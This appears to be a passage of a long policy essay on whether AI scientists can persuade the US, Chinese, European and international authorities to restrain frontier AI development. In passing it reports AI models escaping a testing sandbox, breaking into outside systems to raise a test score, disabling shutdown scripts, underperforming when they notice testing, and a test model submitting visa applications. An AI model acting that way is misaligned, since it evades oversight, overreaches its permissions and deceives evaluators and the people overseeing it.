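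On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Executives can publicly favour the same policy without having agreed to carry it out, so the plaintiffs will need stronger evidence than speeches. But even a weak lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its scientists from meeting their counterparts elsewhere.

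American law generally protects companies that jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. The employees who signed the July statement therefore faced less legal risk than executives who try to arrange a slowdown among themselves. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption for AI safety but welcomed guidance on what companies may discuss. Guidance could let companies exchange test results and warnings, but it probably would not let them agree to delay new models.

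Competition law was much less of an obstacle in the earlier cases. Governments imposed limits on all CFC producers, so DuPont and ICI did not have to agree with each other to stop production. AI companies could avoid the problem in the same way only if the government were willing to impose a limit.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump responded to the pressure. In September he and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for advanced AI. He called the accord "morally binding". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

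Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, Kupor was a venture capitalist, and Michael was an executive at Uber. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and Sacks among the other members. None of these people is an AI scientist. But Ferguson's agency enforces competition law, so he could help provide the guidance that companies lack.

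The members also disagree with one another. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had privately encouraged some oversight, including reviews of new models. By October the Commerce Department was managing those reviews, which had covered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or protect the largest companies from competition. Kupor told Curi that fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete and that the president's instruction was not to hold up innovation. His concern about obsolescence is reasonable, but adjustable rules like those of the Montreal Protocol would partly address it, and the task force has not proposed any.

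At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the council will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last topic is broad enough to include the researchers' fears about automated AI research, but nothing requires the council to consider pacing it.

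The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025) lets Trump appoint up to 24 members to the council and reserves no seats for AI researchers. Two government advisers, one on science and the other on AI and cryptocurrency, were to lead it. The first outside members he named, in March 2026, were mostly technology executives and investors, including Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. John Martinis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, was an exception. Most members of Eisenhower's committee were physicists, so it could examine a weapon without relying on the people who sold it. Trump's council can ask AI scientists for evidence, but those scientists will not decide what it tells him.

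The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account described by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force did tell companies to report dangerous incidents promptly, after a test model at Anthropic submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for these reports, which would be a modest outside check and could give officials evidence they would otherwise get only from company announcements. Otherwise, the administration is relying mainly on the companies to police themselves. Kupor and other officials think independent audits and direct reports to company boards can work almost as well as government oversight, because a board that misleads investors about a danger may violate securities law.

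Trump said that the force would coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. Kupor planned to consult the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries first. AI scientists therefore have access mainly through their employers. If the 120 days run from the first meeting, the task force has until mid-February 2027 to report. In early December, it was too soon to know whether it would recommend anything the researchers had asked for. Congress could act separately, and by the autumn members had introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act.

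### Refusal to work

Researchers who cannot persuade the government may still refuse to help it. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google gave up its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. The employees changed their company's policy, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir.

Anthropic tried something similar as a company. While negotiating with the Pentagon in February 2026, it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human control. The Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which could stop military contractors from using its products, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. In May the Pentagon announced such agreements with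 eight leading AI companies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever", in a post quoted by Tech Policy Press.

In both disputes the government could find another supplier. The Pentagon's reaction in 2026 also made refusal much more damaging than it had been for Google, and other executives could see the damage. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*, traced Anthropic's troubles to its decision not to follow the new rules of Trump's Washington.

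American companies still have some protection because the government depends on them. In June Trump told Axios (2026) that Anthropic had been a national security threat, but that he did not want to shut it down because the United States was beating China "by a lot", a subject he had discussed with President Xi Jinping. Being useful to the government can help a leading company survive a quarrel with it, but does little to help the company persuade the government to slow down, because the company is useful for winning the very race it wants to slow.

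Individual employees have less leverage than companies. The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, made news in September but did not stop any work. A walkout by several hundred leading researchers from multiple companies would be more serious, provided their employers could not replace them.

AI is making researchers easier to replace. By June, Anthropic's models were writing most of the code added to the company's software. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Companies still need people to choose research directions and judge results, so the best researchers may keep their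 influence for some time. But if a few dozen of them can direct work that once needed a thousand people, the other employees' signatures will no longer imply a threat to withhold anything important.

METR's work also shows how much outside experts depend on a company's consent. Anthropic gave METR internal data, but in the published version it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that competitors could use that evidence to move faster. Legislators and independent scientists therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot examine.

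### Company interests and scientific dissent

Many signers of the July statement resemble both Haas's whale scientists and his whaling managers, because they have rare technical knowledge and much of their wealth may depend on the value of their employers. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

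An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic Armageddon*, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an established company obtains rules that keep competitors out. It singled out his proposal to let the government block models that fail safety tests, which could burden developers who give their models away. Sacks mocked the same idea as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor Gavin Baker had repeated, on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, a second-hand claim that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Amodei defended his position in a long post on X.

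The accusation has some merit. A limit that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader, and rich companies can more easily pay for expensive tests. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to quarrel with the Pentagon, or to publicise incidents that could turn customers and officials against its products. Competitors with different positions in the market also supported the July statement. The companies' interests probably have more effect on which rules they favour than on whether they believe in the danger. Officials could judge this better with advisers who understood the models and owned no shares in the companies.

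Some independent experts reject the warnings altogether. Yann LeCun has long dismissed the fear that AI will exterminate humanity. He became the first director of AI research at Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 and shared computing's 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. He thinks language models lack an adequate understanding of the physical world, and that researchers can design more capable systems to remain under control. He has also accused large companies of using such fears to obtain rules against open models. Recent advances in programming and mathematics make it harder to argue that current methods are near their limits, but they cannot show whether people will be able to control future systems.

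Opponents of regulation can cite LeCun, much as supporters of the hydrogen bomb could cite Teller. But LeCun's views do not seem to have been decisive with this administration. Trump and his advisers have mainly pointed to competition with China and the cost of regulation, and they would probably have rejected a slowdown even if every AI scientist had supported one. Disagreement among scientists could matter more in Congress, where a proposal needs the votes of undecided legislators.

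### A national AI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The government has not created one. Its Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, is building a state-run platform for using AI in science. The order requires the Energy Department to apply classification and other security rules to the platform (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025), but private companies still develop the most capable models.

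A single national project would remove some of the obstacles to restraint. Laboratories inside it would no longer compete, the companies would not need an antitrust waiver, and the president could stop the work with one order. A scientific director whom the president trusted might have better access than any AI researcher has now. Better security could also prevent rivals from stealing a model, which would make a delay less risky.

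Most other researchers would lose the access they have. A public statement like the one in July would be very hard to organise inside a secret project, as Szilard found with his petition in 1945. Security clearances normally require American citizenship, so the project would exclude many of the foreigners who now work for American companies. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who signed the July statement, wrote that he, as a foreign national, supported an American-backed effort. An American who objected could not move to a competing laboratory, and after losing a clearance might be unable to explain the objection in public.

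Officials could also keep accidents secret. The public learned about the OpenAI break-in partly because Hugging Face was a separate company that had noticed an intruder and called the police. In a national project, the same models might attack another government computer, and everyone who knew would have to keep it secret. The president would then hear about the danger from the project's managers, who would lose the most if he stopped the project.

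A secret project would probably make foreign governments more anxious too. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that an American Manhattan Project for AI would alarm China and could provoke sabotage. A secret project would also make a mutual slowdown harder to verify, unless Washington let inspectors into the laboratory. The seismic stations in Kazakhstan could detect explosions without revealing how the bombs worked, but researchers have not yet built an equivalent for AI.

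## AI researchers and the Chinese state

The American employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted restraint that would also work on Chinese companies, so they need Beijing's agreement as well as Washington's. Xi Jinping, who leads the Communist Party, and a small group around him have the final say in China, and no independent court, newspaper or legislature can make them reconsider. But China has no single AI project, and competing companies build most of its leading models. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in the country. Scientists who want restraint therefore have few people to persuade, but those people would then have to impose the decision on many competing companies.

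### How advice reaches the leadership

Experts have their most direct access to Xi at Politburo study sessions, where a specialist lectures the party's top leaders. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured on AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University did so in April 2025. At the 2025 session, Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The official accounts include the lecturers' names and Xi's remarks but not the lectures, so it is unclear whether Zheng gave Xi the idea for these systems or explained a policy that officials had already chosen.

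Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only winner of the Turing Award. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025). Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise the same year. The letter was about his scientific work, so it is evidence of his standing, but it doesn't show that Xi has taken his advice on AI.

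Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, has more regular access to policymakers. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, from outside government, and he chaired an expert committee at the Ministry of Science and Technology. In 2021 the committee published ethical norms that called for keeping AI under human control at all times.

In February 2025 several of these experts gained a shared platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It links Tsinghua with other research institutes, some of them inside the government, and its organisers describe it as China's version of the British and American AI safety institutes. It does not appear to test models itself, but some of its members do. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad, though it also advised the government. They found its claim to government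 support credible but could not determine the exact relationship. They also thought that a recent speech by Xi suggested the group might be influencing him, though they inferred this from what he said, not from any record of who had briefed him.

Company founders may have better access than the academics. Within weeks of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both the premier and Xi. Liang has since co-authored a paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", but there is no public account of him telling Xi this. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, responded to the American warnings by wondering whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter such dangers. He said that developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the dangers too.

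Some Chinese models are already advanced enough to get around containment. In August 2026, Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, got around a British testing sandbox, a sealed environment meant to contain it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

### Contact with foreign scientists

A few Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic AI risks in the late 2010s, and foreign colleagues helped to make the subject respectable. In May 2023 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other Chinese academics signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That October, Yao and others met Western scientists near Oxford at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao helps to convene. At a second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines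 for AI, including that no system should seek undue power, or copy or improve itself without human approval.

The dialogues resemble the early Pugwash conferences, and it is just as hard to tell what officials did with the results. The best-documented product of this contact is CnAISDA. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and in June 2024 several Chinese experts said on a panel with foreign guests in Beijing that they wanted one too. Over the next months, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai put themselves forward.

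The government would probably have created a body like this eventually, because it wanted to take part in international meetings. The experts' influence is clearer in the body's purpose. France and India launched their institutes a few weeks before China did, and neither discussed whether people might struggle to control advanced AI. CnAISDA, the Chinese body, took up catastrophic risk again. However, it has no power to restrain a Chinese developer, and its founders had achieved little in domestic policy by the time Singer and colleagues wrote.

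Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety, works on both sides of this exchange. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write an international scientific report on AI risks led by Yoshua Bengio, and in the summer of 2026 the firm brought Bengio and Xue together at a forum in Shanghai. It also tests models and publishes the results. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in May while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August the firm reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These reports give Chinese officials bad news about AI from a domestic source, which they can't easily dismiss as an American attempt to hold China back.

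Other contacts are closer to diplomacy. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), led by the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, has discussed AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The Chinese and US governments did not hold official talks on AI until May 2024. The timing fits the idea that the scholars prepared the way, but by 2024 ChatGPT had given both governments their own reason to talk.

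### From expert warning to official text

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new version of its AI safety framework every September since 2024. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The acknowledgments of the second version list research laboratories, universities, companies including Alibaba and Huawei, and technical bodies close to the government (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Experts therefore helped write the framework, but outsiders do not know who proposed which sentences or what the regulator removed.

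TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) treated loss of control as a distant possibility. It did not rule out that a future AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Six months earlier, the scientists at the Beijing dialogue had included self-copying and power-seeking among their red lines. The overlap suggests that the drafters drew on the dialogue, but they could have found both dangers elsewhere, since AI researchers had been discussing them for years.

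The 2025 version added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". It also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that existential risks were now part of policy.

The committee published the third version on 14 September 2026. The internet regulator's data and technology centre helped draft it, along with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of the danger as already present. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve a test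 score, which fits OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier. Much of this evidence seems to have come from foreign companies and testers who published what had gone wrong.

The most striking addition is in the preface, where the drafters write that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend through recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. American researchers had made the same fear central to their appeal seven weeks earlier. The Chinese drafters did not ask anyone to slow down. They made innovation the "first priority" in their statement of principles and listed foreign export controls among the safety risks, because the controls can cut off China's supply of chips and software.

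The demand for human control is older, and Xue's committee put it in writing in 2021. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines under which users should keep the final say over an AI agent's decisions. In July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", which is almost the committee's wording. But the third framework seems to have taken another phrase from Xi. It calls for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, the three things he had asked for at the Politburo session of April 2025. Similar wording can mean that scientists have persuaded a leader or that officials are repeating him. A ruling party that fears losing control of anything may also have arrived at the demand for human control without scientists' advice.

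None of the frameworks is binding. In a television interview reprinted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng called the third one a ruler that regulators could use to measure companies. TC260 can turn its frameworks into standards quickly, and within four months of the first version it had drafted a list of the standards it would need. The standards that had taken effect by October 2025 were about labelling AI-generated content, a long-standing concern of the Communist Party, which controls information. The agent guidelines come closer to the scientists' worries. Under them, developers must improve their ability to detect and block an agent's improper behaviour and to recover from it, but a company could do all of this while building a more capable agent.

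### Beijing's answer to the slowdown calls

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he listed six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to essential Chinese networks. He proposed strengthening AI security in all areas, which could equally justify caution or building better Chinese models.

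The Chinese government dismissed the American calls, describing some of the warnings as "fearmongering". The *Global Times*, a party newspaper, attacked Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War" tactic. The government said that no country or company could solve the problem alone and backed a framework led by the United Nations, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns Over Technology Risks* (2026).

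Chinese officials had reason to be suspicious. If both countries stopped where they were, the United States would keep its lead, and Trump had said of that lead, "frankly I want to keep it that way." Sun Chenghao, a scholar at CISS, said in Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) that China worried that "security" could become a tool to restrict its technology. Soviet officials had viewed the Baruch Plan similarly. An American proposal would be harder to dismiss if it offered China something in return, such as access to chips, but the United States would then give up part of the lead Trump wants to protect.

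Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, said in the same article that the Chinese government thinks of AI much as it does electricity or the car, as very useful and manageable through regulation. He added that jumps in ability, the automation of AI development and "warning shots" had made the technology a higher priority for the government. Security officials in Beijing, like those in Washington, seem to have responded more to demonstrated hacking than to years of warnings about extinction. The scientists had at least described the danger beforehand, so officials did not have to start from nothing.

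### The Trump-Xi summit

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* predicted that this would end a two-year freeze in talks, which had last been held in May 2024. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

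Chinese and American teams discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two presidents agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In the Chinese account, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Neither government announced an agreement to slow AI development.

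An incident channel could be useful if, say, an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital and Beijing had to decide quickly whether it was under attack. But the channel only helps if the other side answers, and Chinese defense officials declined a call from the Pentagon during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon. It also works only after something has gone wrong, so Thorbecke would rather let companies and researchers exchange safety information directly. Both governments would have to trust them not to give away anything valuable, and in the United States the companies' lawyers already worry about talks between competitors.

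The governments will also need technical advice to decide what counts as an incident, how soon to report it and how much to reveal about the model. This may be the best opening for experts in either country. They could prepare definitions in unofficial talks, as seismologists worked out what their instruments could detect before diplomats argued over inspections. But because AI came up in trade talks before the summit, economic officials may have more say than scientists.

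The September announcements are not evidence that the November round took place. Brookings scheduled an online discussion for 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two governments were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel. Even a successful round would be weak evidence of restraint unless it produced something both sides could use, such as a shared test for dangerous abilities. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared danger but expected competition to hinder cooperation.

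### What Chinese experts can say in public

The Chinese authorities do not seem to forbid scientists from talking about the risk of human extinction from AI. Yao did so at a large conference in Shanghai, and Zeng warned the United Nations Security Council about it in 2023. It would be much more dangerous for a scientist to say that the party was handling the risk badly, or to organise others to demand a change. The 122 scientists who denounced He Jiankui on Weibo in 2018 were criticising one man's experiment, and they asked the government to use its authority. Employees who asked Beijing to put safety ahead of growth would be challenging a priority that Xi has set.

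Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, told AFP that the two countries' safety problems are mostly alike but that in China they "don't get litigated or go viral in public". Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet to "control, not consent". If she is right, counting public statements can't establish how far Chinese experts agree. Many may be more worried than they say, and others may think the danger exaggerated but see no reason to contradict a position Xi has endorsed.

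According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a large state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. Leaders who want to press ahead can therefore find support from a respectable institution without silencing Yao.

Advising officials privately matters more when experts have few other options. An American researcher whom the White House ignores can go to Congress or a newspaper, while a Chinese researcher probably has to keep officials' trust and try again. Chinese experts therefore have a strong reason to present safety as a way to protect national security and orderly growth. They may sincerely believe this, and Matthew Meselson made a similar argument about germ weapons. But experts who can use only arguments that leaders already like will find it hard to ask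 for anything those leaders do not want.

### How much influence the experts have

Changes in official documents support a hopeful reading of the scientists' influence. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" in a decision on national policy. An expert interviewed by the China Media Project thought this was the first document at that level to treat AI as a public safety issue and not only a content control issue. Since then, the risk of losing control of AI has appeared in the frameworks and then in Xi's speeches. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, an American research institute that fears superintelligence, collects statements of this kind. On this reading, the scientists have got much of what they could reasonably expect, and a more serious accident might lead Xi to act on their concerns.

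Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives a more sceptical account of an earlier version of the framework. Many of the intense academic debates about AI governance seemed to have little effect on policy, and the internet regulator was in no hurry to issue new binding laws. McGuire went further in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicting before a summit with Xi that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He wanted a narrow dialogue alongside maximum pressure through export controls. Such pressure might make Beijing take the talks more seriously, but it would also confirm what Sun says China fears.

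The two readings conflict less than they seem. Sheehan (2024) found in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied to geopolitical competition. Xi may sincerely fear an AI that nobody controls and still want China to build it first. The experts have probably changed which dangers officials write down and how they describe them, and they helped create CnAISDA. There is no good evidence yet that they have made the government delay or forbid a model it wanted.

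Chinese companies have also shown some restraint. Moonshot limited Kimi's ability to help with cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI, and Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Either step would count as state restraint if regulators privately asked for it, but the companies also had commercial reasons, since foreign customers and governments might avoid a model known for hacking.

A general AI law would offer better evidence of the experts' influence. A foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up its research on one, and Concordia AI reported in October on drafts written by experts. Readers will be able to compare these drafts with the official text to see which limits survived. If the final law required independent tests for loss of control before release, and a regulator then held back a profitable model that failed, the experts' influence would be much harder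 to doubt. Knowing who had opposed the provision would also help. Rules on labelling and political content are weak evidence of the scientists' influence, because the party wanted those anyway.

Researchers may find it hardest to restrain the state over open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. Nobody can recall a dangerous one after its release. TC260 has warned since 2025 that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones, and the 2026 framework adds that users can remove the safeguards. But open models have won Chinese companies customers around the world, and they also have defensive uses. Hugging Face used a Chinese one to investigate the July break-in after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. In October Concordia AI concluded that China's new export controls on AI would not end open-weight releases. To keep the most capable Chinese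 models closed on safety grounds, the government would have to give up benefits it values in open releases.

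## AI researchers, Europe and international bodies

European governments and Canada have been more willing than Washington or Beijing to let AI researchers help write rules. They also have less to give up, because American and Chinese companies make almost all of the most capable models. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Mistral, the top French developer, is well behind the leaders. The limits these governments seek on frontier AI would mostly restrain companies that another government protects.

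### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These companies must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act leaves most of the details of how to do this to a code of practice.

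The European Commission's AI Office let 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them researchers, write the code of practice. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups could comment on the drafts before the final version came out in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, a company must examine four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must report to the AI Office on the risks before releasing a model. It must also report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious security breach within five.

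The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for them, partly to protect their own start-ups. ChatGPT's success would probably have led to some regulation even without the experts. Their influence is easier to see in the content of the rules, since politicians alone would probably have written more about copyright and false information than about models that escape human control.

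OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

### What the European scientific panel can start

The Act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can then demand documents and evaluate the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

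The panel cannot order any of this, and the Commission may do nothing. But the law gives the experts a way to warn an authority that can act, which AI researchers in the United States do not have. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it responds.

Companies have had more success delaying other parts of the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a simplification package, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Legislators then delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and gave makers of AI for regulated products until August 2028.

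These delays left the duties on frontier models in place. The companies that wanted relief were mostly users of AI or smaller developers, and few had a model above the threshold. European legislators have not yet had to choose between the experts' rules and a large European company those rules would hold back.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has more technical experts inside its government than most countries but fewer laws for them to use. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, employs specialists who try to get models to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, try to defeat the models' safeguards, and check whether the models can act without supervision. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The network had no defenders,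 so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-guarded one.

The institute can test any open-weight model without asking, but it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. It cannot demand a model, insist on more time or block a release, although the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election.

The institute also needed Washington's consent. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until the American government had reviewed them, "because they're American companies", as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The administration had reversed this request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026),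 in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain. But it only restored the institute's earlier access, which the White House or a company could end again.

Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Developers would then have a legal reason to cooperate, but they might release their models in Britain later than elsewhere, and the White House could still object.

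### The leaders' call

On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They had recruited some of the other leaders by text message. According to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), Støre said that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in."

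The call makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise.
3. Members of the United Nations should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

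Its opening paragraphs mention AI systems that had recently got around tests and broken into real systems. It then says "leading scientists and executives are warning" that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), adds that researchers and the heads of the largest American AI companies had given these warnings in recent weeks. Støre and Stubb therefore publicly credited the experts, which politicians seldom do. They might not have acted that month without the break-ins, or if only academics had been worried. But they asked for independent evaluators with real access, which AI researchers had sought for years and a politician alarmed by a hacking incident would not necessarily have thought of.

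At launch the call had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21 and reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Almost every company that could build a frontier model was therefore subject to a government that had not signed.

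The United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Kazakhstan did sign, endorsing the scientists' warnings even though all three are politically centralized. Centralization may make it easier to sign quickly, because no parliament or coalition partner has to agree. But these governments did not promise to delay or give up anything. The Emirates is also building a very large data centre complex with American partners, including OpenAI, and its rulers have not offered to slow that down. Its signature is stronger evidence of its wish for a place in any future institution than of who advised the ruling family.

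### From New York to Paris

Two days after the call, France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked governments to set safeguards. Amodei wanted them to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to establish common tests for misuse and loss of control. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, replied that such worries did not justify constraining AI "with new global governance structure", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming cliques in technology and promoted open-source models. China did not oppose oversight within the UN, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) pointed out, but it would have a veto over anything that reached the Security Council.

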